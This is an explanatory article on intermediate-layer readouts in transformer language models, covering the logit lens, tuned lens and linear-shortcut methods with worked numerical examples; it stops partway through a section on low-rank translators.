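# Accuracy and calibration of intermediate-layer readouts in transformer language models

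## How a transformer predicts a token, and how to read it early

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It does this through a stack of layers, 12 in some small models and 126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Only the result of the last layer becomes the model's prediction, but a readout, or lens, can turn the model's internal state after an earlier layer into a prediction too. Researchers use readouts to follow how a prediction changes from layer to layer, and engineers use them to find out whether a model could stop early to save computation.

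A readout can be judged by whether it predicts the whole model's output, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it shows what the model is computing at that layer. It can succeed on one of these and fail on another. The last is the hardest to establish, because a readout can get the right word from information that the model never uses.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

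Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the space attached. Words in other languages split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle, and Llama 3.1's contains about 128,000.

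For the text "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model gives at least a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form a next-token distribution. The whole model's distribution is its final output. The model computes a distribution at every position in the text, using only the tokens up to that position. To write text, a program picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it and runs the model again.

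### The residual stream

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. The length of each row is the model's width, which is 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. In the simplest designs, the model then adds a second row of numbers that encodes the token's position. The resulting vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

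A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and it is the only part of the model that does so. A feedforward network then works on each position separately. Each part takes a normalised copy of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The value of the stream after layer l is the hidden state h(l), and the next layer changes it as follows:

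h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

F stands for everything the layer computes, and it differs from layer to layer. Attention also makes F depend on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.

Each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, which is how *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains the name "residual stream". Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the last hidden state equals any earlier hidden state plus the sum of all later updates. Layer 10's update is therefore still a term in the sum at layer 40. It is cancelled only if a layer in between adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that some components do this to free up space.

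### From the last hidden state to probabilities

The model first normalises the last hidden state. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the vector's overall scale, so doubling every entry of the hidden state leaves the result unchanged.

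Next the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. This gives each token a score, called its logit, which is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's column. Many models use the transposed embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, describe as the more common choice.

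The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the tokens in the same order but raises the first probability to 0.87. Two readouts can therefore give the highest probability to the same token with very different confidence, and measuring only how often their top token is correct would not distinguish them.

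### Applying the last step to an earlier layer

Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so all hidden states in a model have the same width. The final normalisation and the unembedding matrix can therefore be applied to the hidden state after layer 5, just as they are to the one after the last layer. Applying them directly to an intermediate state is the simplest readout, called the logit lens. *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page, gives an example with the text "Miles Davis plays the", where the early predictions run from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet".

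Because intermediate and final vectors have the same width, the readout can be computed at any layer, but the result may not be meaningful. Softmax returns a probability distribution for any vector of the right length, even one filled with random numbers. The training loss depends only on the model's final output, and Jurafsky and Martin caution that the network "wasn't trained to make the internal representations function in this way".

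The direct readout can miss an answer that an early layer has already computed. Suppose that a model's stream has just two numbers (leaving normalisation aside), and that the unembedding matrix scores "trumpet" by the second number and "piano" by minus the second number. An early layer computes the answer, "trumpet", and records it as a 3 in the first number, giving the state (3, 0). The unembedding matrix does not use the first number, so both logits are 0 and the direct readout gives each word a probability of one half. A later layer then adds 3 to the second number because the first is 3. The logits become 3 and −3, and the probability of "trumpet" rises to 0.998. The readout can also favour a word that has no part in the final output. If one layer stores an intermediate value along the direction for "piano" and a later layer uses and cancels it, a readout between the two layers will favour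 "piano".

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the first of these problems representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. They also warn that if the later layers add much the same vector to every hidden state, the last step may come to depend on that vector, which a direct early reading leaves out.

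Before the first layer, no information has arrived from other positions, so any readout there can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that the direct path from embedding to unembedding can contribute only statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, these statistics compete with a tendency to repeat the input token, because a vector's dot product with itself tends to be large.

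### Entropy, cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Comparisons of readouts mostly use four quantities. These are easy to compute by hand if the probabilities in the "thanks for" example are rounded to 1/2 for "all", 1/4 for "the", and 1/8 each for "your" and "that". Base-2 logarithms give answers in bits, and natural logarithms give them in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log p, with each token weighted by its own probability p. In the example, entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four tokens were equally likely and 0 if one token were certain. Entropy doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so a readout can have low entropy and be wrong.

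Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the actual text. At each position, it is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and it is usually averaged over many positions. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1 bit if "all" follows and 3 bits if "your" follows, so the average over one case of each is 2 bits. Models are trained to minimize cross-entropy.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, so lower is better for both. An average of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, which is what a model scores if it always splits its probability evenly among four tokens, including the correct one.

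KL divergence measures how much a distribution q differs from a reference distribution p. It is the average of log(p/q) over the vocabulary, weighted by p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If p is the example distribution and q gives all four tokens 1/4, the KL divergence is 0.25 bits.

The divergence depends on which distribution is the reference. If the final output splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and a readout gives one of them 1023/1024 and the other 1/1024, the divergence is about 4 bits with the final output as the reference and about 1 bit with the readout as the reference. Belrose and colleagues use the final output as the reference, which heavily penalises a readout for nearly ruling out a token to which the final output gives substantial probability.

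If the text followed the distribution p, the average cross-entropy of q would equal the entropy of p plus the KL divergence from p to q, here 1.75 + 0.25 = 2 bits. Any readout that differed from the final output would then have a higher cross-entropy than the final output. But real text does not follow the model's final output exactly, so a readout that differs from it can have a lower cross-entropy.

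### Agreement and correctness

An early readout can be judged by its agreement with the model's final output or by its correctness. KL divergence measures agreement over the whole distribution, while top-1 agreement measures only whether the readout and the final output have the same most likely token. Correctness is judged against the token that actually came next, or against the right answer to a question.

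Take the text "The capital of Australia is", followed by "Canberra", and a model that leans towards "Sydney". The numbers below are invented.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | KL divergence from final output | Cross-entropy on "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Readout A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Readout B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 bits | 0.51 bits |

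Readout A agrees perfectly with the model's wrong answer, while readout B gives the right answer and so fails to predict what the model will output. A is the one to use for stopping the computation early without changing the model's behaviour, but B would interest someone who suspects that the later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one.

For studying the model itself, it is arguably better to train a readout to agree with the model's final output than to predict the true next tokens. Belrose and colleagues do this because training on the true tokens rewards a readout for learning things the model has not learned. The readout could then predict well but reveal less about the model. Training for agreement removes that reward, but it does not prove that the readout and the model rely on the same information.

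The true next token in a text can differ from the right answer. If a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, predicting "Sydney" lowers cross-entropy on that page but would be wrong on a quiz. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being correct, and researchers often summarise it as expected calibration error. It also depends on which token counts as correct. If a readout gives its top token an average probability of 0.6, and that token matches the next token in the text 60% of the time and the model's own top token 80% of the time, the readout would look well calibrated against the text and underconfident against the model.

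### The iterative inference hypothesis

The iterative inference hypothesis is that the hidden state contains a prediction of the next token, which each layer refines a little. If this is true, a suitable readout should get steadily closer to the final output with depth. It should not if the layers mostly compute intermediate results that a late layer combines into a prediction.

The mathematical case for it comes from image classifiers. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied residual networks, whose layers also add to their input, and Belrose and colleagues carry the argument over to transformers. Write L(h) for the loss that results from sending a hidden state h straight to the last step. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy of the direct readout. If the updates are small, the loss at the end is approximately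 the loss at layer l plus one term for each later layer:

loss at the end ≈ L(h(l)) + sum over later layers of [update · gradient of L]

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A layer's term is negative when its update points away from that direction, and the layer then improves the prediction that the last step would make at that point. Training lowers the loss on the model's final prediction, so it encourages negative terms.

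The argument gives a reason to expect refinement but does not establish it. The approximation weakens when a layer makes a large change. Training also acts on the total rather than on each term, so one late layer could in principle supply most of the improvement while earlier layers did work that no direct readout would detect. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, presents the hypothesis alongside the circuit hypothesis, in which individual components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. It treats the two as compatible, and a single model could well combine them, with a few components retrieving a fact in the middle layers and the rest gradually turning it into a prediction.

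## The logit lens: direct unembedding

The logit lens is easiest to understand from what it leaves out. Let h(L) be the last hidden state of a model with L layers. Because h(L) equals any earlier hidden state h(l) plus all the later updates, Belrose and colleagues can write the final logits in terms of h(l):

final logits = Norm[h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))] · W

Norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. The equation is exact. The logit lens sets all the F terms to zero:

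logit lens at layer l = Norm[h(l)] · W

Applying the unembedding directly to the hidden state at layer l gives the same result as skipping every later layer. At the last layer, the lens matches the final output exactly because no layers are skipped. At earlier layers, it is accurate if the missing updates are small or if they raise every logit by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. The method needs no training or data, only one extra matrix multiplication per reading.

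The derivation assumes that each part of a layer normalises its own copy of the residual stream, without normalising the stream itself. Most current models work this way. A few, such as Meta's OPT 350M, normalise the stream after each addition. Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their tests.

### The original findings on GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens in a study of GPT-2. Its main example applied the largest version of the model, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, to a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Readouts from very early layers were sometimes nonsense. Slightly later layers tended to produce words of the right part of speech or register, and the guesses gradually improved in the layers after that.

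Many of the intermediate guesses were wrong but sensible. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers, while the model's final prediction was a comma. The text continued with "billion", which is arguably closer in meaning to "million" than to a comma.

nostalgebraist also measured how highly each layer's readout ranked the token that the model would finally choose. In most cases the token was already near the top by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first. There were exceptions. One text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers.

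Because the KL divergence from the final output fell sharply after the first layer, nostalgebraist initially inferred that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once. A reader pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop relative to the output does not imply an equally large move away from the input. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, the jump was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the input text stayed especially prominent.

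As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream unchanged, which tends to keep the same directions in use. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and they fail badly in some later models.

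### Failures on later models

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, including GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI. It extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, so nostalgebraist introduced a variant that keeps the last transformer layer:

extended logit lens = Norm[h(l) + F_last(h(l))] · W

F_last is the update that the last layer computes when it receives h(l) in place of its usual input. The variant makes sense if much of the stream's conversion into a form that the unembedding matrix can use happens in the last layer. However, the last layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training, and its attention can bring in information from other positions that had not reached this position by layer l. The extended lens is therefore a less direct reading of a single hidden state.

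Belrose and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 32-layer, 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

They found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. BLOOM's readout also gave the input token a very high probability at many positions, so confidence alone would not have revealed the error.

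Weight tying, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, makes this failure more likely but cannot fully explain it. GPT-2 also ties its matrices, yet nostalgebraist almost never saw the input token ranked first there. Tying also doesn't make early states easy to read in general. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. Even with a trained readout, the tied version's prediction at the input layer was about 9.2 bits from its final output, compared with 7.0 for the untied version. The two versions also differed somewhat in training data, so tying may not account for the full gap. Most models with many billions of parameters now use separate matrices, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

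The logit lens has not become more reliable on recent models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared it with learned affine readouts on Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models of 32 billion parameters. From the first layer, the learned readout ranked the model's final token first at about 20% of positions. The logit lens almost never did so until the final phase of processing, when the updates write the chosen token in a form aligned with the unembedding matrix. Across the eight models they studied, that phase took up the last 21% of layers on average. The number of layers in it barely grew with the depth of the model, so deeper models may well have more layers that the logit lens cannot read.

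*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes cases in which the logit lens spreads its probability over many tokens until the last few layers. The model's prediction may not form until those layers, or it may be present earlier in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. The results of Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the second explanation is common.

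*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) applies the logit lens to eight multimodal models. In five of them, the lens could read the correct answer in the middle layers, but the answer faded before the output. In the other three, the lens found almost no trace of the correct token at any layer. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of those three models still detected a misleading signal in the input with 83–99% accuracy. The classifiers looked for the misleading signal and the lens for the answer, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are evidence against assuming that information is missing when the lens fails to find it.

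Some researchers respond by using only the late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models select a writing system, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, where the decoded words become legible. It treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. The limit seems sensible, but a legible word can still differ from the one the model will output.

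### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary, a two-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. Its unembedding matrix contains the token vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). The hidden state at some layer is (2, 1), and the later layers together add (−2, 1), so the final hidden state is (0, 2). Each logit is the dot product of a hidden state with a token vector.

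| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, logits | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Change from later layers | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Final logits | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit lens, probabilities | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Final probabilities | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |

The lens gives A a probability of 72%, while the model's final output gives B 79%. With the final output as the reference, the terms of the KL divergence are −0.204 for A, 0.855 for B and 0.222 for C, which sum to 0.87 nats, or 1.26 bits. C is never the top token, but it accounts for about a quarter of the total because the lens assigns it a probability near zero.

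If the later layers add (−2, 1) only in response to this particular text, the model's prediction might have been A at this layer and changed later. But perhaps they add (−2, 1) at every position in every text. The stream would then carry a constant surplus in the direction of A that the model always cancels, and the lens would overrate A everywhere. A single reading is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires many texts.

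### Causes of representational drift

The simplest cause is that the later layers' updates have a non-zero average, which the logit lens leaves out. In the example, if the later layers always add (−2, 1), adding that constant to the hidden state before reading it gives (0, 2) and removes the error completely. Without this correction, the lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

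A few dimensions of the residual stream can also take very large or variable values. In EleutherAI's Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two dimensions that dominate the variation in the hidden states. Because these dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, a readout fitted to the last layer can receive values from earlier layers that differ from those it was fitted to.

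Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced extreme values of this sort through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps add them, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late steps cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer adds them and the 31st of 32 layers removes them. They are therefore normally gone before the final normalisation, but they are still present when a logit lens is applied at a layer in between.

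The effect on the readout can be large. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting their mean. For example, the hidden state (2, 1) could have a third entry that no token vector uses. If that entry is 0, the lens with RMSNorm gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03. If it is 100, the division shrinks the other two entries to nearly 0, and the probabilities become 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The tokens keep the same order, but the readout is now close to uniform.

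Sun and colleagues found these extreme values at only a few tokens, which limits the damage. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a milder but more widespread pattern. In four recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a few fixed dimensions stay unusually large across most tokens. They argue that models use these dimensions to control how much normalisation shrinks the others. As evidence, they report that the learned gains on the large dimensions are tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so these dimensions contribute little after normalisation. If they are right, the model relies on the large values, and deleting them before a reading could introduce new errors.

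Representations drift across layers even when outlier dimensions are excluded. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. They compared the matrices in pairs, using a cosine similarity that ignores overall scale. With the two outlier dimensions removed, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. They also observed that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, the only layer whose format the unembedding matrix is fitted to. Adding the same constant to every hidden state cannot correct this drift, because it leaves the covariance unchanged. Correcting it requires a matrix that remaps the directions, and the tuned lens learns both the matrix and the constant.

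The final normalisation has a learned gain and offset that suit the last hidden state, and there is no particular reason why they should suit the state after layer 5. It also divides by a scale computed from the whole vector, so anything missing from the stream changes the scale of everything else. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes in a related method, which estimates the effect of a single attention head on the logits. The usual shortcut holds the scale fixed at its value in the full run. They compared it with the exact effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the last hidden state and normalising again. In GPT-2 Small, the shortcut was off by about 49% of the size of the effect on average. After they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the error was zero. The logit lens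 leaves out whole layers rather than one head, so the change of scale could easily be greater.

Normalisation also lets a model adjust its confidence in a way the lens may miss. The online summary of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", which write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. They barely affect the logits directly, but they change the length of the vector, so the final normalisation scales all the logits up or down together. The strongest of these neurons lower the model's confidence in GPT-2 Small and raise it in GPT-2 XL. A logit lens applied before they act could rank the tokens correctly and still give the wrong confidence.

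According to the same summary, the hidden state at the first position in GPT-2 grows enormously in the early layers and shrinks back only in the last ones. Readings at that position therefore need particular caution, even though the lens works best on GPT-2.

### The logit lens as a jet expansion

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) derives the logit lens from Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one point, called the base point. A jet of order k keeps the terms up to the kth derivative. A jet expansion applies jets to the parts of a network to rewrite the network as a sum of simpler paths from input to output, plus a remainder for what the paths miss.

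Only the model's last step is needed to obtain the logit lens. Write Dec for the final normalisation and unembedding together, so that the final logits are Dec(h(L)). Now approximate Dec around the intermediate state h(l) and evaluate the result at h(L):

order 0: Dec(h(l))

order 1: Dec(h(l)) + Dec′(h(l)) · (h(L) − h(l))

Dec′ is the matrix of first derivatives. The order-0 expression is the logit lens, which leaves out any change in the logits between h(l) and h(L).

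This places the lens in a general framework and explains its error. For a smooth function, the error at order 0 grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the two states, as long as they are close. So the lens should work when the later layers change the state only a little. The derivation does not show that they do, and it applies equally to GPT-2, where the lens mostly works, and GPT-Neo, where it fails. Chen and colleagues state that remainders do not generally vanish at higher orders, and they present the expansions as a way to rewrite a computation for interpretation rather than as close approximations.

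Higher orders also change what the method measures. The order-1 expression contains h(L), which is available only after the whole model has run, so it is useful for studying how the layers contribute to an output but not for predicting the output early. In the three-token example without normalisation, Dec is linear, so the order-1 expression gives the final logits exactly, whatever the intermediate state was. Perfect agreement is therefore not evidence of what the model had computed by that layer.

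Chen and colleagues found that higher-order versions of the logit lens produced more meaningful tokens than the logit lens itself on GPT-Neo-2.7B. For several GPT models, they also measured the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's, averaged over 100 sentences. The similarities were mostly between 0.85 and 1, and were higher at order 1 than at order 0. Some of this improvement is expected because order 1 uses the last hidden state.

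Cosine similarity can also be high between logits that give different predictions. The logits (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but their top tokens differ. Doubling every logit can make the distribution much more confident, yet the doubled logits have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the originals.

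## The tuned lens: learned affine readouts

The logit lens skips the later layers, while the tuned lens estimates their effect from the hidden state. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train an affine map, called a translator, that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The model does not change, and its final normalisation and unembedding matrix turn the translated state into probabilities.

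### Adding a bias, then a matrix

The first step is to put a learned constant b(l) where the logit lens has zero in place of the missing updates:

debiased lens at layer l = Norm[h(l) + b(l)] · W

In the three-token example, training would find the correction of (−2, 1) if the later layers always add it.

A constant does not help when the information lies in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, like the first number in the earlier "trumpet" example. Suppose that (3, 0) stands for "trumpet" and (−3, 0) for "piano". Adding a constant moves both states by the same amount, so the readout still cannot tell them apart. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) copies the first number into the second. The states become (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and the right word gets a probability of 0.998 in each case. The second step adds a matrix of this kind, A(l), which gives the full tuned lens:

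tuned lens at layer l = Norm[A(l) h(l) + b(l)] · W

*Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the method's software library, explains that the method uses an affine map because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". The map's matrix can undo rotation and stretching, and its bias can undo a shift.

If A(l) is the identity matrix and b(l) is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Many later papers write the matrix as the identity plus a correction, so that the correction contains only what the lens changes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses this form and confirms that setting the correction and the bias to zero reproduces the logit lens.

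The same translator applies at every position in every text, and its only input is the hidden state at that position. If a later attention step copies a name from earlier in the text, the translator cannot supply the name unless the hidden state already carries some trace of it. But a translator can perform some of the later layers' computation. In the "trumpet" example, it copied the answer into the second number, just as the later layer did. A correct reading therefore does not show whether the model had already finished a step or the translator finished it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a limitation, because the learned maps may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output.

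### The training objective

Training chooses A(l) and b(l) separately for each layer to minimise the average KL divergence, with the final output as the reference:

loss at layer l = average over positions of KL(final output ‖ tuned lens at layer l)

Training a tuned lens is a form of distillation, in which one system learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. It needs no labelled data, and each position provides a target probability for every token in the vocabulary.

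Training a readout on the true next tokens would reward it for learning things the model has not learned. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, for example, Billa (2026) put a small nonlinear network in front of the unembedding matrix of Google's Gemma-2-2B and trained it on correct answers. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", this readout was right 100% of the time at its best layer, while the model was right 60% of the time. On arithmetic, the figures were 90% and 66%. Billa takes the gap between this readout and the logit lens as a sign that the model encodes some information nonlinearly. That may be true, but a readout that beats the model could also have learned some of the answers from its own training examples.

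Using the model's own predictions as the training target is not best for every purpose. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains an encoder to summarise a model's activations and a decoder to predict text from the summary. Its developers expected an improvement when they replaced the ordinary next-token loss with a KL loss against the model's predictions, but measures of the encoder's interpretability seemed to level off earlier. The decoder is not affine and the aim was to find readable concepts, so the result is not direct evidence against the tuned lens's objective.

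The KL loss also explains why a learned bias reduces the lens's marginal bias, its tendency to overrate some tokens on average. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the readout's probability for that token minus the final output's. If the bias could move each logit independently, training would settle only when these differences averaged zero for every token, so that the readout and the final output gave each token the same average probability. The actual bias vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, and it is applied before the normalisation, so it can only approximate this. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much lower marginal bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity.

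### Training recipe and cost

Belrose and colleagues initialise every translator to the identity, so training starts from the logit lens. They use stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly. Where possible, they use text from the validation set of the model's original training data and hold back a separate part for evaluation.

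The tuned lens for GPT-Neo keeps the last transformer layer and applies it after the translator, as in the extended logit lens. This readout is not affine, and its results are not strictly comparable with those for models such as Pythia, where the translator's output goes directly to the final normalisation.

Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. Many later studies use the same training recipe. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses the same number of steps and tokens per step, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) reuses all the original settings for models that answer questions about images. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, increases the number of steps with model width, from 250 for models less than 1,000 dimensions wide to 500 for those up to 2,000 and up to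 750 for wider ones.

There is some evidence that 250 steps can be too few. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained several kinds of lens on GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps. At step 250, the KL divergence was still 12–35% above its final value. However, their learning rate was set to decay over 1,000 steps and was still high at step 250, so a run planned for 250 steps might have done better. On Llama 3 8B, they planned for 250 steps, and the divergence levelled off before the end.

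Other researchers have kept the loss but changed the optimiser. Pettyjohn and colleagues use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, uses Muon, which makes each update to a matrix close to orthogonal so that a few directions don't dominate it. Billa also used Muon, training on 100 million tokens, which took about eight hours per model on one consumer GPU. Billa compared the resulting lens for Pythia 2.8B with the one EleutherAI had released by measuring how often each gave the correct answer at each layer. The two profiles had rank correlations of 0.94–0.99, depending on the type of question. The optimiser therefore seems to have little effect on the layers at which answers appear, although a high rank correlation does not mean that the lenses give the same probabilities.

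### Translators and new unembedding matrices

An alternative to a translator is to train a new unembedding matrix for each layer. This is more flexible, because it can give each token any direction, but it needs many more parameters.

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The parameters for one layer are:

translator: 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million

new unembedding: 4,096 × 128,256 ≈ 525 million

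The new unembedding is about 31 times as large as the translator, a ratio roughly equal to the vocabulary size divided by the width. Across all 32 layers, the translators have 537 million parameters and the new unembeddings have 16.8 billion, about twice as many as the model itself.

Belrose and colleagues also trained new unembeddings, but these needed considerably more steps and larger batches than translators did, and often had worse perplexity. The problem was probably the training rather than the form of the readout, since, leaving normalisation aside, a new unembedding could represent any translator followed by the old unembedding. Training is harder because a new unembedding has to learn a direction for every token, including rare ones that seldom have a high probability in the training text. A translator starts with the directions the model learned during its much longer training.

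Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, in which an affine map joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. The tuned lens uses an affine map to join a layer to the last step of the same network.

### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method at the same time. They fit a matrix by linear regression to predict the last hidden state from an earlier one:

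minimise over A: sum over examples of ‖A h(l) − h(L)‖²

The model's own last step then turns the predicted state into probabilities. The map has no bias term. The method can also link any two intermediate layers.

The regression is trained to match the whole hidden state, while the tuned lens is trained to match only the output distribution. Suppose one dimension of the last hidden state has values around 100 but no token vector uses it. Ignoring normalisation, an error of 5 in that dimension adds 25 to the squared error but doesn't affect the output. An error of 1 along the direction for "trumpet" adds only 1 to the squared error but multiplies the odds of "trumpet" by about 2.7. The regression is therefore fitted partly to dimensions that hardly matter for the prediction.

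The two objectives also treat uncertainty differently. If the vocabulary has two tokens, an early state might be equally likely to lead to a final logit for the first token that is 6 higher than the second's or equal to it. The final probability of the first token is then either 0.998 or 0.5, and the KL loss is lowest when the readout gives the average, 0.75. Regression instead predicts the average final state, where the logit gap is 3 and the probability is 0.95. In this case, regression makes the readout too confident, even though the top token is the same.

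Regression needs much less data and computation than training the tuned lens. Yom Din and colleagues used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, compared with the tuned lens's 66 million tokens. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's at 28–45% of positions and was among the model's top ten at 62–82%. Until layer 44, the shortcut's top-1 agreement was more than 20 percentage points higher than the direct readout's.

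The difference was larger on BERT, a model that fills in masked words. In the first ten layers, the direct readout's top token was almost never among BERT's top ten. From layer 3, the shortcut's top token matched BERT's more than 25% of the time. For 50 sentences, the researchers also judged by hand whether each readout's top five words fitted grammatically. Across all layers, 85% of the shortcut's words did, compared with 53% of the direct readout's.

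A further experiment suggests why a map that uses only one position can do so well. In the 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues replaced only the attention parts of all layers after a given one with linear maps, so that those later layers received no new information from other positions. Accuracy fell less than when they replaced the feedforward or normalisation parts. They suggest the model often gathers most of the context it needs in its early layers, although they call part of this explanation speculative.

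Neither group compared the accuracy of its method with the other's. The regression objective has remained in use. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), for example, replaces the matrix with two thin ones that pass the hidden state through a layer 1% as wide as the model, which reduces the number of parameters by 98%.

### Smaller translators and cheaper losses

A translator's size grows with the square of the model's width. For Llama 3.1 405B, a full set would have 33.8 billion parameters. Two groups reduced this in 2026 with low-rank translators, which write the correction to the identity as a product of two thin matrices:

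translated state = h + B(Ah) + b

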